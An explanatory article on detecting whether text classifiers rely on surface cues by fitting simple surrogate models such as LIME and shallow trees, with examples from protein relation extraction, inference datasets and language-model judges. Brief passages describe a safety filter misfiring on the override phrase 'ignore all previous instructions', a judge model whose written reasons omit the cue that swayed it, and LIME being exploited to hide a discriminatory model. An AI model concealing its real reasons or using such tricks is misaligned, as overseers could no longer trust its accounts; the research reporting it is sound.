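# Testing whether a text classifier relies on surface patterns by fitting a simple surrogate model to its predictions

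## Why a high test score can hide reliance on surface patterns

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, often with a score for how probable that label is. Classifiers separate spam from ordinary email, sort customer messages into praise and complaint, and find statements about particular proteins in research papers. Most classifiers today are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. Developers gather texts, get the correct label for each one from human annotators or an existing database, and run a training procedure that gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. They usually start with a network that has already been trained, often BERT, a language model that Google trained on a large body of unlabelled text. The further training on labelled examples is called fine-tuning.

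A close match with the training labels proves little, because a large network can memorise them. Developers therefore keep some labelled texts out of training and test the finished classifier on them. The simplest score on this held-out test set is accuracy, the share of texts that receive the right label. An accuracy of 90% is good evidence that the classifier will be right about nine times in ten on further texts from the same source, but much weaker evidence about which features of the text it used. The classifier may depend on surface patterns, which a program can compute without understanding the text, such as whether a certain word occurs, how long the text is, or how many words stand between two names.

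### What a random split leaves in place

Developers usually make the held-out set by splitting the collection at random, so both parts contain the same accidental patterns. If the complaints in a collection happen to be longer than the compliments, the same will be true in the test set, and a classifier that uses only length will score well.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training set was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but could only guess when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their position and ignored their shape. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all distinguished the original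 pictures equally well, so no test set from the same source, however large, can show which of these a network relies on. The paper also describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

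A random split of text data can also inflate the test score by putting near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. In *Memorization vs. Generalization*, Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021) examined AIMed, a collection of biomedical passages in which annotators had marked the proteins that interact. A sentence that names three proteins yields three examples, one per pair, with almost identical wording, and shuffling sends some of them to the training set and others to the test set. They compared random splits with splits that kept all examples from one document in the same set. BioBERT, a version of BERT with further training on biomedical papers, had an F1 score of 77.9 on the random splits and 64.4 on the document splits. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right (precision) with the share of true cases it finds (recall). Two older networks lost about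 as much. Splitting by document removes this overlap, but a classifier can still score well by relying on a cue that runs through the whole collection.

### The signature in the emails

Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023), in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization*, describe such a cue in a hypothetical study of customer emails. Researchers draw 500 emails at random from each of two firms and want to identify the positive ones. Firm A treats its customers better than firm B, and the emails from firm A carry the signature "FROM-ORG-A". A neural network reaches over 90% accuracy by using the signature as its main sign of a positive email, while a simpler model that uses words such as "great" and "mediocre" reaches 75%. The researchers test their code, run a significance test, and wrongly conclude that the network is better at judging customers' sentiment.

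The signature alone could produce such a score. If 450 of firm A's emails are positive and 450 of firm B's are negative, the rule "positive if the signature is present, otherwise negative" labels 900 of the 1,000 emails correctly without using any of the customers' words. A random split gives the test set roughly the same proportions, so the rule scores about 90% there too. At a third firm, where 70% of the emails are positive and none has the signature, the rule labels every email negative and its accuracy falls to 30%. The word-based model will probably lose some accuracy there too, but words like "great" still indicate a positive email.

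### Spurious correlations, heuristics and meaning

Some reliance on surface patterns does little harm. Elangovan and colleagues distinguish three things a classifier may learn: spurious correlations, reasonable heuristics, and the meaning that matters for the task. A spurious correlation links a surface pattern to a label in the collected data but has little to do with the task, like the link between the signature and a happy customer. A heuristic is a surface pattern with a sensible reason behind it. A model that calls a film review positive because it contains "good" has learned a heuristic. It will be right about most reviews but wrong about sarcastic ones and sentences such as "it's still not a good movie". Elangovan and colleagues had found that sentence in 2021 in the test half of a standard sentiment dataset whose training half contains "good movie". To get it right for the right reason,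 a classifier has to account for how the words affect each other's meaning.

Spurious correlations do the most damage because there is no reason for the pattern to keep predicting the label in texts from a different source. Someone has to judge whether a pattern is relevant to the task, since computing it does not show this, and people sometimes disagree.

### Why "the new data were different" is an incomplete explanation

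When a classifier does badly outside its test set, developers commonly say that the new texts were "out of distribution", meaning that they came from a different mix of texts than the training data. Elangovan and colleagues think this explanation is too easy to give. Researchers have no agreed way to decide whether a given text is in or out of distribution, so developers can apply the label to almost any text after the classifier gets it wrong. They also attribute the failure to the new texts, when the cause may be what the classifier learned from its training data.

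The medical paper *Internal and external validity* (Patino and Ferreira, 2018) defines internal validity as the extent to which a study's results are true of the population it examined and are not due to errors of method. External validity is the extent to which the results also hold for other patients in other settings. A study without internal validity supports no conclusions, so its external validity is irrelevant.

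The conclusion that the network was better at judging sentiment is wrong even for the two firms' emails, regardless of what happens at a third firm. A classifier that has learned to rely on "good" but was never trained on "heartwarming" has a different problem. It does roughly the intended task on its own data and needs a broader sample of language. A developer who attributes both failures to different data will collect more text, which may or may not weaken the effect of the signature, when deleting the signatures would have been easier. The usual explanation is true but incomplete. The third firm's emails do differ, but the difference does harm only because the network depended on the signature.

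### Two tasks where surface patterns are tempting

Elangovan and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in two tasks. One was relation extraction, which means determining whether a text states a particular relation between two named things. In this case, the relation was one protein modifying another, as reported in the abstract of a research paper. Elangovan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale protein-protein post-translational modification extraction with distant supervision and confidence calibrated BioBERT*, had built a dataset for this task because the protein database IntAct listed over 100,000 interactions between human proteins but recorded a chemical modification for fewer than 4,000 of them. *GenPTM* (Bhowmik, Ross and colleagues, 2026) still describes databases that cover few modifications and fall behind the literature.

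One abstract in the 2022 dataset reports that the protein AKT1 acts by "direct phosphorylation of NR3C1", meaning it attaches a phosphate group to NR3C1. That pair has the label "phosphorylation". The abstract also mentions the protein PTEN. IntAct records no modification between PTEN and either of the other proteins for this paper, so those two pairs are negative examples. A biologist would get the three labels from what the sentences say, but a program could get them by checking whether both names share a sentence with the word "phosphorylation". That program would also label AKT1 and NR3C1 "phosphorylation" if the sentence reported that the experimenters found no phosphorylation of NR3C1 by AKT1.

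In natural language inference, the classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). For example, the premise might be that a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. The hypothesis that there are at least three people on the dock is then an entailment, the hypothesis that she sells the sticks to support her family is neutral, and the hypothesis that she takes no money for them is a contradiction.

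The answer should depend on both sentences. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018), the source of the example, showed that in a widely used dataset called SNLI, the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the answer. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use negation words such as "nobody" and "no" when writing contradictions. Because of this and similar habits, a simple classifier given only the hypothesis labelled 67% of the test examples correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

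Classifiers trained on such data learn the cues. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT on a later inference dataset and found ten surface patterns associated with particular labels. They then had a language model edit the patterns out of examples without changing the correct answer. For nine of the ten patterns, including negation in the hypothesis and words shared by the two sentences, the edit lowered the probability BERT gave to the associated label.

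People also disagree about whether shared words are a spurious cue. Elangovan and colleagues call word overlap a heuristic, and a premise that contains most of the hypothesis's words does often entail it. Ravuru and Srivastava consider overlap spurious because it has no logical bearing on whether the inference holds, unlike the sentiment words in a film review, which are what a sentiment task measures. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" share every word, yet neither entails the other, which supports treating overlap as spurious.

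### Current language models

Models newer than BERT, which dates from 2018, still have part of this problem. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested language models in a common use, judging which of two answers to a question is better. They altered something that should not affect the verdict, counted how many verdicts changed, and subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again. By this measure, swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two models from 2024, but only 1 to 6 for five models from 2026. Rewriting one answer in an emotional tone still changed 29 to 38 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 models.

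The result on tone needs some care, because an angry or cheerful rewrite may also make an answer less clear, and clarity was part of what made one answer better than the other. The same study provides cleaner evidence from eight models that return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text, so they are classifiers in the strict sense. Swapping the order of the answers changed 8% to 24% of their verdicts, although the prompt told them to ignore the order. Most models of this kind are language models with extra training for the purpose, and two of the eight derive from Qwen3.8-27B. Adding a sentence claiming that most people preferred the worse answer changed 26% and 27% of those two models' verdicts, compared with 6% for Qwen3.8-27B itself. Neither alteration changes the wording of the answers, so the changed verdicts cannot come from what the answers say.

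Safety filters, which flag harmful requests to a chatbot, can also rely on surface patterns. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on one such filter, describes harmless prompts that the filter flagged because they opened with an instruction to ignore all previous instructions, a phrase typical of attacks.

Asking a model for its reasons does not reliably reveal the cues it uses. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one answer as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, yet its written reasons never mentioned the dates. Many classifiers give no reasons at all, but their predictions are always available to examine.

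Elangovan and colleagues proposed a test, drawing on an earlier explanation method called LIME, that needs only a set of texts and the classifier's predictions for them. The tester computes a few surface patterns for each text and fits a simple, readable model, called the surrogate, to predict the classifier's answers from those patterns alone. If the surrogate agrees with the classifier far more often than expected by chance, the classifier may be relying on those patterns, and there is reason to doubt its predictions on new text.

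## Fitting a simple model to a classifier's predictions

To fit a surrogate, the tester runs the target classifier on each text and records the label or score it outputs. The true labels aren't used, so nobody has to annotate the texts. A program turns each text into a short row of numbers, one for each surface pattern. The tester fits the surrogate to predict the recorded outputs from these rows, then checks how closely the surrogate's predictions match the classifier's.

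Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's predictions match the classifier's. It doesn't depend on whether the classifier is right, so a surrogate that copies every prediction, including the mistakes, has perfect fidelity. A surrogate with high fidelity may still miss whatever makes the classifier good at its task. Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers in *Faithful to What?*. In several cases, a surrogate with high fidelity predicted the true values less accurately than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

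A surrogate can imitate the classifier around a single text (local) or over a whole collection (global). Elangovan and colleagues proposed a global test, although they drew on LIME, which is a local method.

### LIME, a surrogate around one text

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to explain one prediction at a time. For a text x, LIME looks for the simple model g that solves

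ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

f is the target classifier, and f(z) is the probability it gives to a chosen label for a text z. G is the family of simple models the tester allows, L measures how poorly a model g approximates f near x, πₓ defines "near", and Ω(g) penalizes complexity. The explanation, ξ(x), is the "argmin", meaning the g in G that makes the sum of L and Ω(g) smallest.

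Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models for G. The classifier takes the text itself as input, but the linear model takes only z′, a list of ones and zeros that records which of the original words are still present. It multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results.

To get data for the fit, LIME deletes words from x at random. It draws the number of words to keep, then draws which ones, and runs the classifier on the result. After doing this many times, it fits the linear model by minimising a weighted squared loss:

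L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the altered text and the original. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance, which is zero for identical texts and grows as more words are removed. The exponential kernel πₓ turns that distance into a weight between 0 and 1, so the surrogate's errors on lightly edited texts count most. The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows.

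The complexity penalty Ω(g) is zero if at most K words have a non-zero weight and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME selects words with Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights. When this penalty is heavy enough, every weight is zero. As this penalty is reduced, words enter the model one after another, and LIME keeps K of them. It then refits their weights by ordinary least squares, because the Lasso penalty shrinks them.

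The tester chooses the number of altered texts and the value of K. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 altered texts and ten words in their simulations. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), which applies LIME to a filter for harmful prompts, used 1,500 altered texts and 25 words.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier of customer emails has learned to depend on firm A's signature, as in the hypothetical study of two firms. It gives the invented email "Terrible service FROM-ORG-A" a 0.80 probability of being positive. Keeping at least one of the email's three words gives seven versions. A real run would draw thousands of samples and repeat these versions many times, but this example counts each one once. The weights use cosine distance and σ = 0.25.

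| Words kept | Classifier's probability | Proximity weight | Surrogate's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| terrible, service, signature | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| terrible, signature | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| service, signature | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| terrible, service | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| signature | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| terrible | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| service | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

With K = 2, Lasso brings in the signature first and "terrible" second. It leaves out "service", which makes no difference to the classifier's output. The weighted fit, with a constant term, is then

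g = 0.285 − 0.171 × (terrible present) + 0.679 × (signature present)

The signature adds about four times as much as "terrible" takes away, which explains how a complaint came out as positive.

The classifier in the table is not linear. Deleting the signature lowers the probability by 0.70 if "terrible" is in the text and by 0.50 if it is not, so no single weight can reproduce both. LIME's weight of 0.68 is close to 0.70 because most of the versions near the original contain "terrible". The surrogate's prediction is badly wrong only for the text "service", which is far from the original and so has little influence on the fit. If all seven versions had counted equally, the weights would have been 0.62 for the signature and −0.23 for "terrible".

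### The newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of about 20,000 messages from online discussion groups. The classifier's held-out accuracy was 94%, but for one post LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Removing the message headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

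To find out how much this mattered, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier's accuracy on these pages was 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained a second classifier of the same type after removing many of the unhelpful features by hand. Its accuracy was lower on the newsgroup test set (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

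Ribeiro and colleagues then asked crowd workers to choose between the two classifiers. The workers knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each condition had 100 workers, and each worker saw explanations of six posts, with up to six words per explanation. Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in every condition, but they did best when LIME supplied the explanations and a selection procedure picked posts whose explanations together covered as many of the influential words as possible.

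Other workers tried to improve the worse classifier by marking words for removal. Ten people each reviewed ten explanations, and retraining without each person's marked words produced ten new classifiers. Five more people then worked on each of those, and another round of the same kind brought the total to 250. Accuracy rose on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. With the selection procedure, workers removed 200 words on average, including 174 that at least half of the workers had marked. Each round took an average of 3.6 minutes.

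These results depend on LIME finding the words that a classifier uses. To check that it does, Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers on reviews of books and DVDs, limiting them to ten features per review so that they knew which features LIME should find. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features on average.

In another simulation, the researchers added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other. In the final test data it appeared in 10% of both, so it no longer helped predict the class. The researchers trained pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. A simulated user rejected any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the classifier with fewer predictions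 that depended on such features. Across 800 runs, the simulated user chose the better classifier more often with explanations from LIME than with those from a method that removes the most influential words one by one.

Unlike real users, the simulated user could always recognise an artificial feature. A smaller experiment tested whether people can recognise one. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor image classifier to call any animal on snow a wolf and any other a husky. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look may explain some of the change, but the drop in trust is large.

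### Surrogates for a whole collection

Global surrogates are older than LIME. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, an algorithm that imitates a neural network with a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a label. TREPAN replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's predictions. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of data in the lower branches because each question divides the remaining examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating more examples and labeling them with the network, so that it can consider at least 1,000 before choosing each question.

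TREPAN first expands the branch where the tree's agreement with the network could increase most. It scores each branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. A branch that 30% of cases reach, with 20% disagreement, scores 0.06, so TREPAN expands it before a branch that 10% of cases reach, with 50% disagreement, which scores 0.05.

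Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples to which the tree and the network give the same label. On four tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and finding protein-coding regions in DNA, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%, with trees of at most 15 questions. The trees were somewhat less accurate than the networks, but on all four tasks they were more accurate than the trees that two standard algorithms grew from the true labels. On one task, that second difference was not statistically significant.

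Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) applied the global approach to long texts in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*. Their target was DR-CAML, a neural network that takes a hospital's summary of a patient's stay and gives a probability for each of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes. For each code, they fitted a separate linear model to predict the logarithm of DR-CAML's probability, using only which words appear in the summary. They measured fidelity on held-out summaries from a dataset of 47,724.

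The surrogates reproduced DR-CAML's ranking of summaries well. For an average code, the surrogate gave a summary that DR-CAML had assigned the code a higher score than one it had not about 98% of the time. The surrogates' outputs had a correlation of 0.79 with DR-CAML's, while the outputs of models of the same size fitted to the true codes had a correlation of −0.20. The surrogates were therefore clearly imitating the network rather than just learning the task independently.

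The surrogates were much worse at reproducing DR-CAML's yes-or-no decisions. Measured against those decisions, their F1 score was 0.416 over all decisions together and 0.052 averaged over codes. Wood-Doughty and colleagues think the cause was probably the scale of the surrogates' outputs, which were not proper probabilities but were still cut off at 0.5. A better cut-off might have raised the scores. *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes* (2022), which fitted linear models to a larger medical coder, cites another hypothesis for the low precision of such surrogates, that each code has its own separate model. The DR-CAML surrogates would have seemed far less faithful in a test that compares labels than in one that compares rankings.

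### What the two forms can miss

LIME creates variations of one text, Wood-Doughty and colleagues used only real texts, and TREPAN used both real and artificial examples. Deleting one word and nothing else shows how that deletion changes the output. In real texts, features tend to occur together, so a global surrogate may attribute the effect of one to another. But text with words missing is often ungrammatical and may be unlike anything the classifier was built to handle. Wood-Doughty and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can exploit LIME's reliance on artificial inputs to build a discriminatory model that looks harmless under LIME.

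A surrogate that is faithful to the classifier around one text may not be faithful around others. In the worked example, the signature has a weight of 0.68, but deleting it from an email that already says "excellent, thank you" may hardly change the probability. Ribeiro and colleagues write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but this inference is only a little safer. It holds if the surrogate imitates the classifier nearly perfectly overall, whereas a surrogate that agrees with the classifier on 90% of a collection could disagree with it on every text in some small group.

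Both forms can detect only patterns that their features can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains images by greying out patches, and no set of patches can express an overall tint. For text, a surrogate whose features record only which words are present cannot express word order or the distance between two names. It must treat "AKT1 phosphorylates NR3C1 but PTEN does not" and "PTEN phosphorylates NR3C1 but AKT1 does not" alike, because they contain the same words. If a relation classifier did depend on distance, deleting any word between the names would bring them closer together and change the score slightly. LIME would then spread the effect over all the words in between, producing a list of unrelated words with small weights. To detect reliance on distance, the tester has to compute the distance and give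 it to the surrogate as a feature.

### Labels, probabilities or log-odds

The surrogate can predict the classifier's labels, its probabilities, or a transformation of them. Labels are always available, and Cohen's kappa compares them. But they omit the classifier's confidence, since probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same label. If the email classifier returned only "positive" or "negative", with a cut-off of 0.5, the presence of the signature would predict the label in all seven rows of the table. The surrogate would give "terrible" no weight, although deleting the word raises the probability from 0.80 to 0.95.

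Probabilities show how confident the classifier is, but a linear surrogate can predict values outside their range of 0 to 1. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), have no such limits. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.90 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. Because the step from 0.90 to 0.99 is now slightly larger than the step from 0.50 to 0.90, differences among texts about which the classifier is almost certain have a large effect on the fit. This is useful for studying small influences, but a distraction when only the predicted label matters.

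Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Fidelity* that a tester can often obtain log-odds even for a commercial language model whose internals are secret, because some providers return the probabilities of possible output words. They compared eleven language models, using one as a stand-in for another. Models whose answers matched often differed in which prompt words mattered, as measured by deleting one word at a time. Their stand-ins were far more complex than the surrogates described here, but the result is a reason not to treat matching outputs as proof that two models rely on the same parts of the input.

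### Scoring the surrogate on held-out texts

Fidelity, like accuracy, needs to be measured on held-out data, because a flexible surrogate can memorise the classifier's outputs. Near-duplicates, such as several protein pairs from one sentence, should again all go on the same side of the split.

In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) fitted surrogates to six neural networks that grade school essays, using 61 measurable features such as sentence length and vocabulary. One surrogate was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The others were linear regressions on a few summary scores that combined the features. The forest reproduced 81% to 95% of the variation in the networks' grades, against 26% to 86% for the regressions. However, they scored the forest on a held-out fifth of the essays and the regressions on the essays used to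 fit them, which complicates the comparison.

In-sample scores usually overstate how well a model predicts new data, so the comparison favoured the regression, and the forest still scored higher. The regression's advantage was probably small, because a model with at most ten summary scores as inputs can memorise little about more than 12,000 essays. An in-sample score for the forest would have meant little, because 100 trees can fit much of the noise in their training data.

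### How much LIME's output varies

Because LIME deletes words at random, two runs on the same text can give different explanations. Fixing the random seed prevents this (*Green LIME*, 2025), but it doesn't make the explanation more likely to be right. *S-LIME* (2021) reports 100 runs of LIME on one case from a tabular breast cancer dataset, each using 1,000 artificial samples and selecting at most five features. Only three features appeared consistently. The paper attributes the inconsistency to the random sampling and to Lasso, which makes LIME more likely to select irrelevant features.

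The problem affects some texts more than others. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) ran LIME 100 times on individual newsgroup posts. For one post about cryptography, LIME picked the same three sensible words every time. For a post from the religion groups, the words varied between runs, and many of the frequently picked words were uninformative.

More samples make the explanation more stable but require more calls to the classifier. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023), Burger, Chen and Le explained predictions by BERT and two related models using between 1,000 and 7,000 altered texts, and compared each result with the one from the default of 5,000. On two collections, the ranked word lists were 82% and 84% similar on average. On long film reviews, the average was 71.5%, and with fewer than 4,000 samples, even a slight change in the number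 of samples produced a very different list. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), when the number of samples is large, the weights settle on values that a formula can predict, and these values are meaningful for linear classifiers and simple decision trees.

LIME's explanations can also be unstable when the text changes slightly. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) altered sentences from film reviews, for instance by introducing typos or dropping words, and compared explanations of BERT's predictions before and after. The word LIME ranked as most important changed in 74% of 180 comparisons. With a simpler method that deletes each word in turn and uses no random sampling, the top word changed 59% of the time, so much of the variation probably came from BERT's sensitivity to the edits.

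Stable explanations can also be wrong. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, measured both stability and accuracy for explanations of a neural network on eight tables of data. The weights from ordinary linear LIME hardly changed between runs, with an average similarity of 0.98 or more on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. But the surrogate reproduced only 24% to 89% of the variation in the network's outputs near the point being explained. On a table of Californian house prices, the similarity was 0.999 but the share of variation reproduced was 30%. Replacing the linear model with a smoothed decision tree raised that share to 96%. The similarity score compares all the weights at once and barely changes when two minor features swap places, which may be why LIME looks much more stable here than in *S-LIME*, which counts consistently selected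 features.

A linear global surrogate avoids LIME's sampling noise, because fitting it twice to the same texts and outputs gives the same weights, though different texts may give different weights. It can still fit the classifier poorly. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, lists an overly simple surrogate and inadequate features among the causes of low fidelity. Both can affect a global surrogate just as much, and adding more texts will not fix either.

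## Choosing the surface features and the surrogate's capacity

The result of a surrogate test depends on the features and on the surrogate's capacity, meaning the range of rules it can represent. If the features leave out the cue that the classifier uses, or the surrogate is too simple to express the classifier's rule, agreement between the two models will be low and the test will understate the classifier's reliance on surface patterns. With enough features and a flexible enough surrogate, agreement can be high even for a classifier that does its task properly.

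### Features for relations between proteins

Elangovan and colleagues used four kinds of features to imitate BioBERT's predictions about protein pairs. They illustrated these features with the sentence "GENE_A interacts with CHEMICAL_C and binds to CHEMICAL_C and CHEMICAL_D", in which the placeholders stand for names.

One kind of feature is each name's share of the words in the text. Another is the length of the shortest stretch of text that contains both names and a given trigger word, a word such as "interacts" that signals a relation. A third is the smallest of these lengths across all trigger words. The last is the share of sentences that contain both names, which is 0.4 for an abstract with both names in two of its five sentences.

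The table gives the values for the pair that Elangovan and colleagues use, CHEMICAL_C and GENE_A, and adds the other chemical for comparison.

| Feature | CHEMICAL_C and GENE_A | CHEMICAL_D and GENE_A |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical's share of the ten words | 20% | 10% |
| Gene's share of the ten words | 10% | 10% |
| Shortest span with "interacts" | 4 | 10 |
| Shortest span with "binds" | 6 | 10 |
| Shortest span with any trigger word | 4 | 10 |
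| Share of sentences with both names | 1 | 1 |

According to the sentence, GENE_A binds to both chemicals. A classifier that accepted a pair only if the shortest span was under eight words would find the first relation and miss the second.

### The risk in reading predictions to find features

Elangovan and colleagues found these features by searching BioBERT's predictions on the protein task for patterns that might explain them. This is a reasonable way to get ideas, but a tester who tries many ideas on the same predictions will find some that fit by chance. Scoring the surrogate on those predictions will then overstate its agreement with the classifier. The risk is greater when one label is rare. BioBERT labelled only 24 of the 352 pairs in the protein test set positive, so a pattern could look convincing because it fit just a few texts.

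The usual precaution is to read one set of predictions, settle on the features, and then score the surrogate on another set. Elangovan and colleagues partly followed this precaution by also fitting surrogates to BioBERT's predictions on a fresh sample of abstracts, where agreement was even higher. However, they kept only BioBERT's high-confidence predictions, which may be easier to imitate.

Features designed around one classifier may miss the cues that another one uses. On a second task, which involved relations between proteins and chemicals, the handcrafted features added almost nothing to a surrogate that already had the words. That classifier may not have relied on distance, or it may have relied on a feature that nobody computed. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs good handcrafted features and assumes that a few patterns dominate. A network like BERT could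 learn thousands of rare patterns, so low agreement with the surrogate doesn't rule out reliance on surface patterns.

### Naive Bayes and a shallow tree

Their simpler surrogate was Naive Bayes, an old method that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It gives each label c the score

score(c) = log P(c) + Σ n(w) · log P(w | c)

and picks the label with the highest score. P(c) is the share of texts with label c, n(w) is the number of times the word w occurs in the text, and P(w | c) is the share of words in texts with label c that are w. Elangovan and colleagues limited it to the 100 most common words for each label to prevent overfitting, which allows at most 200 words for the protein task, 300 for inference and 600 for the six labels of the chemical task. Since the labels share many of their commonest words, the real number is probably much lower. A rare word that gave the label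 away would not make the list.

Naive Bayes cannot express a rule such as "the word 'phosphorylation' matters only if the names are close together", because each word adds the same amount wherever it appears. The second surrogate, a decision tree, can express such rules. Its inputs are the Naive Bayes prediction and the handcrafted features, an arrangement known as stacking. Elangovan and colleagues limited the tree to a depth of four, so it applies at most four yes-or-no tests to any text and has at most 16 endpoints. A tree given only the Naive Bayes prediction could do little more than repeat it, so if the stacked model agrees with the classifier much better than Naive Bayes does, the handcrafted features must account for most of the gain.

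*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the choice of capacity as a trade-off between fidelity and simplicity, with the same form as LIME's objective. The complexity penalty might be a tree's depth or the number of rules, and a factor λ sets how much fidelity the tester will give up for a simpler surrogate. If only a complex surrogate fits well, the paper recommends publishing readable summaries with it.

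Limiting the surrogate's capacity makes it easier to read, and the argument for the test also depends on the surrogate being simple. Elangovan and colleagues argue from Occam's razor that if a simple model reproduces a classifier's behaviour, there is no evidence that the classifier has learned anything beyond the patterns in that model. If the classifier were a BERT model, a second BERT given the full text and trained on its predictions might copy it almost perfectly, but this would not show that the classifier relied on surface patterns.

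### Known cues in inference data

For natural language inference, Elangovan and colleagues took their features from earlier work, which avoids the risk of tailoring the features to the predictions under test. They used the words, the lengths of the premise and the hypothesis, and whether each contained a negation. All of these except the premise's length and negation come directly from the 2018 study by Gururangan and colleagues.

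That study found that length was informative because of how the crowd workers wrote. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis had nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer. Workers often seem to have written entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Every word of the hypothesis was in the premise in 8.8% of entailments, compared with 0.2% of the other examples. The instructions may also have introduced some cues. They gave a sample entailment that mentioned "animals outdoors" for a premise about two dogs running through a field, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words that most strongly indicate entailment in the dataset.

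The classifier that labelled 67% of SNLI correctly from the hypothesis alone used single words and pairs of neighbouring words. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into the examples this classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second.

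None of the five words most strongly linked to contradiction in SNLI occurred in more than 3.2% of contradictions. A surrogate with one feature for negation and one for length will therefore miss most of the cues in the hypotheses. This may partly explain why Elangovan and colleagues found only low agreement with BERT on SNLI, although hypothesis length did appear at the top of their trees. Agreement was also higher when Naive Bayes used words from the hypothesis alone than when it used words from both sentences. Each SNLI premise comes with hypotheses of all three kinds, so premise words give almost no information about the label, and including them uses up places on the list of 100.

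Newer datasets still have such cues. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) trained models on SNLI hypotheses without the premises and tested them on inference examples written by GPT-4. The paper reports accuracies of 82% for Naive Bayes and 88% for BERT, compared with 64% and 72% on SNLI. The surrogate's capacity also matters, since BERT scored six to eight points higher than Naive Bayes on the same text by using cues that a sum of word weights did not capture.

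*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, may have fewer surface patterns that reveal the label. Two versions of the language model Gemma 3 had F1 scores of 21% to 29% when given only the hypothesis, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. The evidence would be stronger if the models had trained on the dataset's hypotheses. Without that training, a general-purpose model cannot learn the writers' habits, and "neutral" is a sensible answer when there is no premise.

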